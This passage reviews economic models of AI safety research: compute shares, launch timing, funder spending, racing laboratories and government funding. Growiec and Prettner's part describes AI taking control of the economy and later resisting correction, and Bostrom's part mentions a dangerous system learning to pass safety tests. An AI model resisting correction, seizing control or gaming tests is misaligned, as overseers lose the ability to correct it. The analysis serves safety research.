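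The catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, with a 75% probability at full speed. Gan takes this figure and the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both are the group's judgments, not estimates from data. He also runs a version that starts from a 25% probability.

The assumed productivity of safety research is also based on a judgment. The AI Futures Project puts the risk at 40% if developers have to show that their systems are safe before continuing. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start. To match that figure, a year of safety research at the usual 5% share has to cut all later hazard by 64%. Nobody has measured safety researchers achieving an effect close to this size, and the large benefits of safety research in the model depend on this assumption. The paper is a single-author preprint.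 Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and says he checked all of its output.

### Why safety research comes first

A regulator in the model tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without taking too much from customers. In the main case, customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. The table shows the best rules Gan found that leave capability research at 50%, so no advance in AI arrives late:

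| Rule | Safety share | Chance of catastrophe | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | 1.39 |
| One higher share throughout | 14.8% | 57.7% | 0.86 |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | 0.74 |
| Twelve stages | over a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% | 0.71 |

The twelve-stage rule nearly halves cumulative risk. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

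Early safety work lasts quite a long time under the two-stage rule, which keeps the higher share until F reaches 0.3, about 12 months into the period. By then, only about an eighth of the full-speed danger has passed.

Customers lose less when the laboratory takes a given share of compute from them early on, because it has fewer chips then and its models are worse. By the end, the same share is worth about 8.5 times as much to them. A given share spent on safety produces the same amount of knowledge in any month, but early knowledge protects against more of the danger because more of the danger is still to come.

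Both safety learning and the value of customer services have square-root returns in the model. If no limit on either share gets in the way, the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute is therefore

s/i = constant × [σ · X(t) / V(t)]².

Here, i is the customers' share, X(t) is the cumulative risk still ahead, and V(t) measures the value to customers of a given share of compute. Growth in compute, after discounting, raises V by 5.7% a month. When squared, this growth makes the ratio fall by at least 10.46% a month. Better models and shrinking danger make it fall faster.

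The ratio rises only if σ grows fast enough to outweigh both the growth of V and the fall in X. Model quality increases tenfold over the period, which alone raises V by a factor of √10, or 3.16. If safety research becomes more productive as AI becomes more capable, a productivity increase of more than 3.16-fold over the period is therefore necessary to reverse the decline, but not sufficient. With danger arriving as it does at full speed, Gan's condition implies that productivity would have to rise about sixteenfold before the ratio increased at any date.

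### Why Jones and Aschenbrenner get the opposite timing

In Jones's and Aschenbrenner's models, society devotes a larger share of its effort to safety as it grows richer, provided that the curvature of utility is high enough. In Gan's model, the share shifts from safety work to customer services as AI improves. Gan attributes the difference to three assumptions.

Gan's regulator has a single budget for lost services and counts them the same at every date. Customers receive far more services by the end of the period, but the regulator doesn't become more willing to give them up. In the growth models, by contrast, the wealth effect makes people willing to give up more as they get richer. If Gan valued services by their logarithm, growth in compute and quality would no longer make a given share more valuable to customers, which would remove a major reason for doing safety work early.

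In Gan's baseline, danger also ends with the 18-month period. Each month that passes leaves less danger for new safety knowledge to reduce, so the value of that knowledge falls quickly. In the growth models, danger can last for centuries, so almost all of it would remain after an 18-month delay. If danger continues after the period, Gan's ratio falls more slowly, but it still falls when the productivity of safety research is constant.

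The third assumption is that safety learning depends on the share of compute that safety researchers receive rather than the amount. After a year, a 5% share contains four times as many chips as it did at the start, but under this assumption it produces no more knowledge. This is hard to justify if safety researchers use those chips for experiments. If the part of safety learning that needs compute grew with the square root of total compute, as capability research does, the growth of compute would cancel out of the ratio. The minimum decline of 10.46% a month would then disappear, although shrinking danger and better models would still favour early work.

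Both results can be right. A society might devote more to safety over several generations, while a laboratory within it does most of its safety work in the first year of an 18-month race through dangerous levels of capability.

### Who should give up the compute?

The laboratory could also take compute for safety research from capability research. This slows development, which gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each new level of capability but also prolongs exposure to state risk. In the baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure. Moving a percentage point of compute to safety from capability research reduces cumulative risk by 25% more than moving a point from customers.

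That advantage depends on how productive safety research is. If its productivity is less than about a sixth of the baseline, the longer exposure matters more, and taking compute from customers lowers risk more.

Customers also lose from a slowdown, because better models reach them later. They also wait longer for the compute that becomes available when capability research stops at the end of the period. If they can use that compute at once, the longer wait is a large loss. The table shows the effect of giving safety one more percentage point of compute, starting from the rule that gives it 14.8% throughout. Customers' losses are measured in days of average service during the 18 months.

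| Where the compute comes from | Reduction in cumulative risk | Cost to customers | Reduction per day of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 6.9 days | 0.0048 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the released compute | 0.041 | 11.6 days | 0.0035 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 6.5 days | 0.0063 |

Slowing capability research sacrifices less than drawing on the other source if customers will receive less than 63.5% of compute once the period ends. This condition holds in the third row of the table, where they receive 45%, but not in the second, where they receive 95%.

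This threshold depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. Capability research becomes the better source of extra safety compute in both cases if the regulator may take more than about 30% of customers' services, because the little compute customers have left is then very valuable to them. It also becomes the better source if it starts with more than 64% of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. Gan calculates from Anthropic's registration statement that at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. If all of that were capability research, extra safety compute should come from slowing it. But the 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the true research share could be below 64%.

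The value of extra services matters at least as much. Gan assumes that it rises with the square root of their quantity, an exponent of one-half. If the exponent is one-quarter, safety work should take its resources from capability research, whatever customers can use. If it is three-quarters, those resources should come from customer services, even if customers cannot use the released compute. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to AI prices suggest that extra services lose value much faster than the square root implies. This favours slowing capability research, though buyers may respond more strongly over longer periods.

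At the 11.5% limit, allowing the twelve-stage rule to slow capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most another 0.9 percentage points. At a limit of 69%, it lowers the chance from 30% to 21% if customers can use the released compute, and to 14.5% if they cannot. When such slowdowns are worthwhile, they come mostly at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before all of the later dangers, and state risk is still low then.

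### Uncertainty about how well safety research works

Gan also considers 13 versions of the model that differ in how safety research works. For each version, he compares a fixed rule, chosen before knowing which version is true, with the best rule for that version. If safety research doesn't also advance capability, using the fixed rule raises the risk of catastrophe by less than 0.3 percentage points. Regulators could be badly wrong about how productive safety research is and still choose nearly the right shares.

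They would be much less able to estimate how safe those shares make anyone. In the baseline, raising the safety share to 14.5% for the whole period cuts cumulative risk by 37%. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the same policy cuts it by less than 12%, and the chance of catastrophe is 98% at full speed and 97% with the extra safety work. These levels are so high partly because Gan keeps the underlying dangers fixed, so weaker safety research also removes much of the protection on the full-speed path. Even so, the small benefit from extra compute is a serious problem for anyone relying on the fall from 75% to 51%.

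Safety research that also advances capability makes it harder to choose a rule. Suppose a unit of safety compute speeds up capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research does. Moving compute from customers to safety research then brings better models sooner, so customers lose fewer services than the regulator expected. A regulator who knew this could have required more safety work, and not knowing it raises risk by up to 5.9 percentage points at the 11.5% limit. Any rule would also be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to decide which experiments count as safety research.

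The model has only one laboratory, which can fall up to 12 months behind the full-speed schedule. This limit stands in for a rival that might overtake it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two competing firms that decide whether to keep to a slower pace together.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Other models treat the launch of advanced AI as a single event and ask how long people should wait for safety to improve. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the danger of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human abilities across the board, against the danger of living without it. Suppose that the risk from launching falls at a rate a while people wait, and that waiting carries a hazard rate m from other causes. The chance of surviving both is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

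p = m / (a + m).

If launch risk falls by 10% a year and other dangers threaten extinction at 0.1% a year, the launch should wait until launch risk is about 1%. Binder points out that a government worried about its own survival would accept a higher launch risk. If the risk to its survival were 1% a year, it would launch once launch risk fell to 9%.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that without superintelligence they would live another 40 years on average, which means a death rate of 2.5% a year. A successful launch would give them medicine that extends life expectancy to about 1,400 years. Waiting does much more harm under these assumptions, because people die of ordinary causes in the meantime.

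The next table applies both approaches to a launch that starts with a 50% risk of killing everyone. It leaves out discounting and differences in the quality of life.

| Yearly rate at which launch risk falls | Binder: launch at a risk of | Binder: wait | Bostrom: launch at a risk of | Bostrom: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 50% | none |
| 5% | 2% | 65 years | 32% | 9 years |
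| 10% | 1% | 39 years | 19% | 9 years |
| 20% | 0.5% | 23 years | 11% | 8 years |
| 50% | 0.2% | 11 years | 5% | 5 years |

Two people can agree completely about safety research and still disagree by decades about when to launch the AI, if one counts future generations and the other counts only living people. In Bostrom's calculations, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, people would die before waiting reduced the risk much, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes acceptable.

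In Bostrom's basic model, discounting the future by 3% a year makes people wait longer to launch, because the centuries of extra life count for less against the risk of dying now. If life after a successful launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can have the opposite effect, because waiting postpones the better life.

Safety improves in these models simply because time passes. A society can use them to work out how long to wait for safety research, but not how much research to do or when to do it.

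### Does safety research get easier as AI gets stronger?

Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which results will carry over. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use its abilities in their research. He therefore assumes very fast progress for a few weeks or months after AGI arrives, fast progress for about another year, and slower progress once researchers have solved the easier problems.

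In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Sometimes the best plan also includes speeding up the work before AGI to reach the productive period sooner. In Gan's model, by contrast, a laboratory that slows down should do so mostly at the start.

Much of this disagreement comes from when the danger occurs in each model. In Bostrom's model, the catastrophe happens at launch, so researchers can study a finished AGI without setting off the main risk. He also considers a pause during which AI makes the world more dangerous in other ways, and finds that doubling the ordinary death rate shortens the best pause modestly. In Gan's model, a powerful AI can cause a catastrophe in any month that it exists, and state risk is highest near the end, so a long pause with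 a nearly finished system adds a lot of risk in exchange for research time. Bostrom's plan therefore depends on people being able to contain an AGI while they study it.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) examines a company that learns about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use may reveal problems sooner, but the company cannot undo it. Waiting preserves the option to stop but delays the benefits. The regulator may know less than the company, and the company may care less than the regulator about harm to others or gain more from success.

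They prove that a cap on how far the company can expand in each period gives the best possible worst-case outcome. The regulator adjusts this cap as evidence arrives, and the company can always go more slowly. When there are finitely many levels of technology, the regulator would never later have reason to replace this policy, and no other policy with the same worst-case guarantee has that property. The theorem supports this type of rule but gives no figure for how fast anyone should develop AI.

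Koh and Sanguanmoo briefly extend their model to safety research. In each period, researchers have some chance of making a dangerous technology safe, and that chance stays the same or falls as the technology becomes more widely used. Harm may be easier to control while a technology is still used on a small scale. If so, safety research is especially valuable during a slow early stage. Bostrom, by contrast, expects the best opportunities for it to come after AGI exists.

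Gan's baseline lies between these two positions because σ stays constant. But it also assumes a tenfold rise in the productivity of capability research, so AI becomes much better at capability research but no better at safety research. That is a strong assumption, especially since much safety research also consists of writing code and running experiments on models.

It has a limited effect on Gan's timing. If safety research also became ten times as productive, that would fall short of the sixteenfold rise his condition requires, and the ratio of safety work to customer services would keep falling. But if safety research also benefited from the growing number of chips, this ratio could rise at first. Whether a laboratory should do most of its safety work early therefore depends on how much AI help and extra compute together raise the productivity of safety research.

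Early results may also stop being useful. In one of Gan's variants, safety knowledge from the start of the period has lost half its protective effect by the end. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is then 87%, and a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers it to 77%, compared with a fall from 75% to 58% in the baseline. Bostrom's burst of progress would help in this case, but he assumes that research will go that way. The burst would also need researchers who had already trained for the work.

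Stronger systems also let developers base the launch date on test results. In Bostrom's example, the risk when AGI arrives could be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely, and a system's chance of failing a safety test equals its risk. Leaving aside any safety progress, one pass lowers the expected risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second lowers it to 12%. Failing the first test raises it to 80%. The best plan is to launch fairly soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it fails. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay after a failure and a dangerous system cannot learn to pass.

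### Spending money before the date is known

In the Center on Long-Term Risk model, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, a single funder wants AGI to go well but doesn't know when it will arrive. Each year the funder can pay for safety research, buy influence over the companies that develop AI, or save. Unlike a laboratory's compute, the money can be saved for later, and savings earn a return. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases, barely rising at first, then climbing steeply and finally levelling off.

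Research grows each year according to

Ṙ = x^0.3 − 0.03 · R,

where R is the stock of research and x is the year's spending on it. The exponent of 0.3 strongly favours steady spending. Ten times as much money in one year buys only twice as much research, so spreading a sum evenly over ten years produces about five times as much as spending it all at once, before interest and loss of relevance. The second term means that existing research loses 3% of its value each year. Influence fades much faster, with a half-life of less than three years.

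The table gives the share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030, on the authors' best guesses:

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

Cook and Corlouer put actual spending at no more than 3% a year. The funder spends faster when AGI is likely to come soon, because money left over afterwards does nothing for safety. If the problem is hard, the funder spends heavily at once when AGI is near, but when AGI is decades away it can be better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve.

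If a warning let the funder spend a tenth of its money in the last six months before AGI arrives, the chance of success would be 36% higher in relative terms. In the model, the funder also spends more in the years before the warning, even though a warning might seem to be a reason to save. Cook and Corlouer find this result somewhat surprising.

The case for early spending depends partly on how fast research loses relevance. To choose a rate, Cook asked how much research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. His guess of 1% to 30% implies a yearly loss of about 4% to 15%. The model uses 3%, which favours early research slightly more than his most optimistic guess does.

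Several other inputs are just as uncertain. The model has about 40 adjustable parameters, and Cook says he gave some of them no more than five minutes' thought. More than half of the money he counted when estimating the funder's starting budget belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and soon disappeared. A poorer funder should spend more slowly at first, because it has to save to reach the steep part of the curve. The authors think the model's biggest weakness is its treatment of other people's research. If universities and companies would solve most of the problem anyway, the funder's timing hardly matters.

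## Will firms and governments fund safety research in time?

Most of the timing results so far assume a planner, regulator or donor who wants to prevent catastrophe and controls the resources to do so. In practice, many companies and governments decide separately how much safety research to pay for, and each gets only part of the benefit.

### Who benefits from safety research

The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and minister Andrew Leigh, describes survival as a global public good. If one country pays to lower the risk of extinction, every other country becomes safer for free. Each government therefore has a reason to let others pay for secure laboratories or disease surveillance. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't vote, buy insurance or pay anyone to protect them.

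Governments may neglect prevention even when their own citizens would benefit soon. SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks had given plenty of warning before Covid-19, yet in early 2020 many rich countries lacked protective equipment and enough tests. Leigh's explanation is that successful prevention is harder to notice than the response to a crisis, because nothing dramatic happens.

Companies have strong reasons to make technology more powerful, because they can sell the result. Some safety research also pays for itself, since customers want reliable products. But the faults customers notice may not be the ones that could end civilisation.

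Safety ideas can also protect a laboratory's rivals. Suppose three laboratories create equal amounts of danger and one discovers how to halve its own. Total danger falls by a sixth if it keeps the discovery secret and by half if all three use it. A laboratory that wants to survive should therefore share the discovery. But before anyone makes the discovery, each laboratory can wait for another to pay for the research.

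### How late a developer starts

Suppose a research programme costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk of catastrophe while it runs. A catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and without the programme the risk doubles every two years. A planner starts the programme when the risk reaches 0.002% a year, because halving it then saves an expected $1 billion a year. The owners of a company worth $1 trillion can lose only 1% of what a catastrophe would cost, so they wait until the risk is 100 times as high, about 13 years later.

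| Share of the loss the developer bears | Yearly risk when it starts | Delay compared with the planner | Extra risk during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.002% | none | none |
| 50% | 0.004% | 2 years | 0.003% |
| 10% | 0.02% | 6.6 years | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.3 years | 0.29% |

In the last row, waiting saves the company about $13 billion and imposes an expected loss of about $286 billion, almost all of it on other people. If f is the share of the loss that the developer bears and g is the growth rate of the danger, the delay is

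ln(1/f) / g.

Faster growth in danger shortens the delay, but the developer still starts safety research at a risk 1/f times as high as the planner would accept. If that research takes five years to produce anything useful and the developer has not planned for this, the danger grows almost sixfold in the meantime.

Making the developer liable for the whole loss would remove the gap in principle. But a court can't collect more than the company is worth, and no court would exist after an extinction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that well-designed private liability can still deter unsafe launches of AGI, because it affects decisions before the launch. Compulsory insurance or a fee that rises with the risk could have this effect, much as a tax on dirty production does in the clean-technology model. Someone would still have to estimate the risk to set the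 premium or fee.

### When developers race

Competition gives developers another reason to neglect safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) extends his model of one AI laboratory to three. Each laboratory chooses how much compute to put into capability research, with the safety share fixed at 5%. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys all three, and the winner of the race gets a commercial prize.

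Gan calculates how much safer one more month of development time would have to make the world before a laboratory accepted the delay:

| Who decides | Fall in cumulative risk needed to accept a month's delay |
|---|---|
| All three together | 0.0025 |
| Each separately, if speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.0075 |
| Each separately, if speed does affect who wins | 0.083 |

The first figure is the monthly discount rate. The second is three times as high because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates by moving fast. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest.

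When they race, the three laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they choose one research share together, they take 69 months and the chance is about 6%. Gan sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes his laboratories race at the assumed speed, so these figures don't show that competition explains the speed of real AI companies. When the laboratories choose together, they consider only their own gains and losses, so their decision isn't the planner's.

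Rules about safety spending can also make the race faster. In Gan's model, if a regulator raises the share of compute that every laboratory devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, to 53.6%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development, so in his model it may make development safer without slowing the race.

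In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided jointly. In reality, publication takes time and companies keep some research private. Foreign rivals could also use whatever they published.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to lead to catastrophe. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

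They also find a critical number of firms above which reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet all the firms keep racing. Below that number, reaching AGI is worthwhile for a firm even after allowing for the danger.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains 10 if AGI is safe, a catastrophe costs every firm 30, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6. A firm that loses gets no prize but faces the same danger, so losing is worth −0.4 × 30, or −12. Every firm would be best off if nobody built AGI, but each would rather win than lose. UChicago Harris (2026), in an account of the paper, suggests that this helps explain why some AI executives warn about the technology and ask for regulation but continue to build it.

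Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the market is below the critical size, but more dangerous if the market is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with two or three firms and safer in a crowded one, although it would delay AGI in both. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

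The two models differ on whether one cautious firm can slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three laboratories makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

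Greater danger may not stop a race either. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, countries or firms rush to deploy AGI under a wider range of conditions when the catastrophe would be more damaging. This result depends on the assumption that whoever comes second is doomed anyway. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) finds a dangerous race even when everyone values winning much less than avoiding catastrophe. In its pure-strategy equilibria, all competitors, including those who care more about the danger, choose the same level of safety restrictions.

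### How much should governments spend?

Governments could pay for the research that companies neglect. Jones estimates how much would be worthwhile for the United States, using

δ(x) = (1 − φ) · δ₀ + φ · δ₀ · e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk of extinction over the period without spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, x is spending per person, N is the population and α is how effective the spending is. In his baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which is avoidable, and spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part.

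In the March 2025 version, these values lead to spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives spending between 5.9% and 29.5% of GDP. Jones also draws the main parameters at random 10 million times. Average spending across the draws is 8.1% of GDP, and 65% of them justify spending at least 1%. A third justify spending nothing, because the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it.

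These shares are too high for the benefits Jones describes. He calculates that people would pay at most about 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the avoidable risk. Yet in the baseline they spend 158% of a year's GDP over the decade and remove only two-thirds of it. The formula compares the cost of one year's spending with the protection from ten years of it. Counting all ten years' costs, and leaving everything else the same, changes the results considerably:

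| Risk over ten years | Whose lives count | Yearly spending by Jones's formula | Yearly spending with all costs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | people alive today | 15.8% of GDP | none |
| 2% | people alive today | 23.2% | none |
| 1% | today's people and as many future people | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | people alive today | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | people alive today | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With all costs counted, people who care only about those alive today should spend money to reduce the risk once it is above about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, but those estimates weren't limited to the next ten years.

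His rough calculation suggested spending 1.8% of national income, but that is also a total for the decade, so the yearly figure is about 0.18%, or $56 billion for the United States. This is still far more than the zero in the first row of the table, because the rough calculation assumes that the first few billion dollars remove much more risk than they do in the full formula. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

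Actual spending is probably well below even the lower of these positive figures. Stanford GSB (2026) reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and considers the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Ord estimated in 2020 that about $100 million a year went to work aimed specifically at existential risk. He used a narrow definition, but even if the total were now 100 times as high, it would be less than a fifth of $56 billion.

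Even when a large programme is worthwhile, governments may not pay for it if they decide separately. Take the 10% risk in the last row of the table, and imagine that the United States consists of several equal countries. Each government counts only its own citizens' lives and chooses its spending in response to what the others spend. With all costs counted, the same formula gives:

| Number of governments | Share of GDP that each spends | Remaining risk |
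|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | none | 10% |

The danger and the available research are the same in every row, but five governments acting separately spend nothing on a programme that would be well worth its cost if they paid for it together. Jones counts only American lives, so real countries that shared the cost could justify spending more than the United States would by itself.

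### Why the response may come too late

In the growth models, people can see the danger and move resources into safety as it rises. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give several reasons why this might not happen with advanced AI. Developers are racing, and no agreement between them is credible. Regulation comes late and has mostly dealt with privacy and intellectual property. Even if one country solved these problems, they argue, the solution would fail unless China and other rivals cooperated.

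Companies also have an incentive to let AI make more of their decisions, because people decide slowly and a competitor that automates will have lower costs. Growiec and Prettner expect that this could eventually leave AI in control of the economy, and that people could not take control back. Safety research would have to succeed before then, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards.

The danger could also appear long after AI takes control. Growiec and Prettner write the chance of catastrophe as

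p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄.

The first term, p₁, is the chance that people build AI able to do all economically valuable work, and p₂ is the chance that this AI then takes control. The third, p₃, is the chance that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and p₄ is the chance that, if they don't, they come to conflict later and the AI resists correction.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 19%, and a third of that risk comes from AI that seemed safe when it took control. Halving p₃ lowers the total only to about 16%, because more systems get past the first danger and face the second. Halving p₄ as well lowers it to 11%. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers as illustrations, but the formula shows why research that makes AI safe at first may reduce the risk much less than its funders expect.

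They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety, because a planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction. This willingness to pay supports more spending if research can reduce the risk at a reasonable cost. But Jones's model shows that people may be willing to pay a lot to remove a danger and still have no programme worth funding.

### How far is policy from the optimum?

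Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. They combine Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If the risk stays constant, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

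If a life is worth $10 million, that risk amounts to an expected loss of about $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A programme that costs $34 billion over the decade would be worthwhile if it removed a thousandth of the risk. If the true risk were ten times lower, the programme would have to remove a hundredth of it. Shulman and Thornley's examples of what such a programme could fund include prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment and safer laboratories. Shulman and Thornley rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis because concern for all future generations could justify sacrifices that voters would never accept.

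Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner, by contrast, gives up no consumption for safety until about 2049, although the hazard rate in their simulation is also about 1% per decade. The disagreement is largely about how much spending reduces the risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula, giving up 1% of consumption lowers the hazard rate by 2%. At that rate, Shulman and Thornley's programmes would cost almost five times what they were worth, so their argument needs programmes at least five times as effective as the formula assumes. A few cheap and neglected projects could easily be that effective, even if most safety spending isn't.

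Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that slowing technology lowers risk only if policy fails severely and for a long time. This claim is about state risk and a slowdown of all technology at once. It can be true even if Shulman and Thornley are right that current policy is far from optimal.

Suppose a government values survival only a tenth as much as the planner but responds to danger in the same way. With the 2024 simulation's parameters, it starts making sacrifices about 80 years later than the planner, and the hazard rate peaks near 0.9% instead of 0.18%. The chance of permanent survival drops from 65% to roughly 10%. Faster progress still lowers cumulative risk, because the government eventually becomes rich enough to protect people. But a ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by only about 0.1 percentage points, far less than better policy would.

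Slowing down is safer under a different kind of failure. Suppose the government will never give up more than 10% of consumption to reduce risk, which lowers an initial hazard rate of 0.1% to 0.081%. The hazard rate then rises with technology, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 145 years if technology grows by 2% a year, about 226 years if it grows by 1%, and about 856 years if it stops growing. Slowing down helps here because the government never changes its policy. If it would drop the limit once people were richer, slower growth would also delay that change.

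How long a failure must last before slowing down is safer depends on how long the danger lasts. A government that needs five years to respond would miss only a small part of a danger spread over centuries, but it would miss all of the 18-month danger period in Gan's model. Even with the model's 12-month pause, it would be about two and a half years too late.
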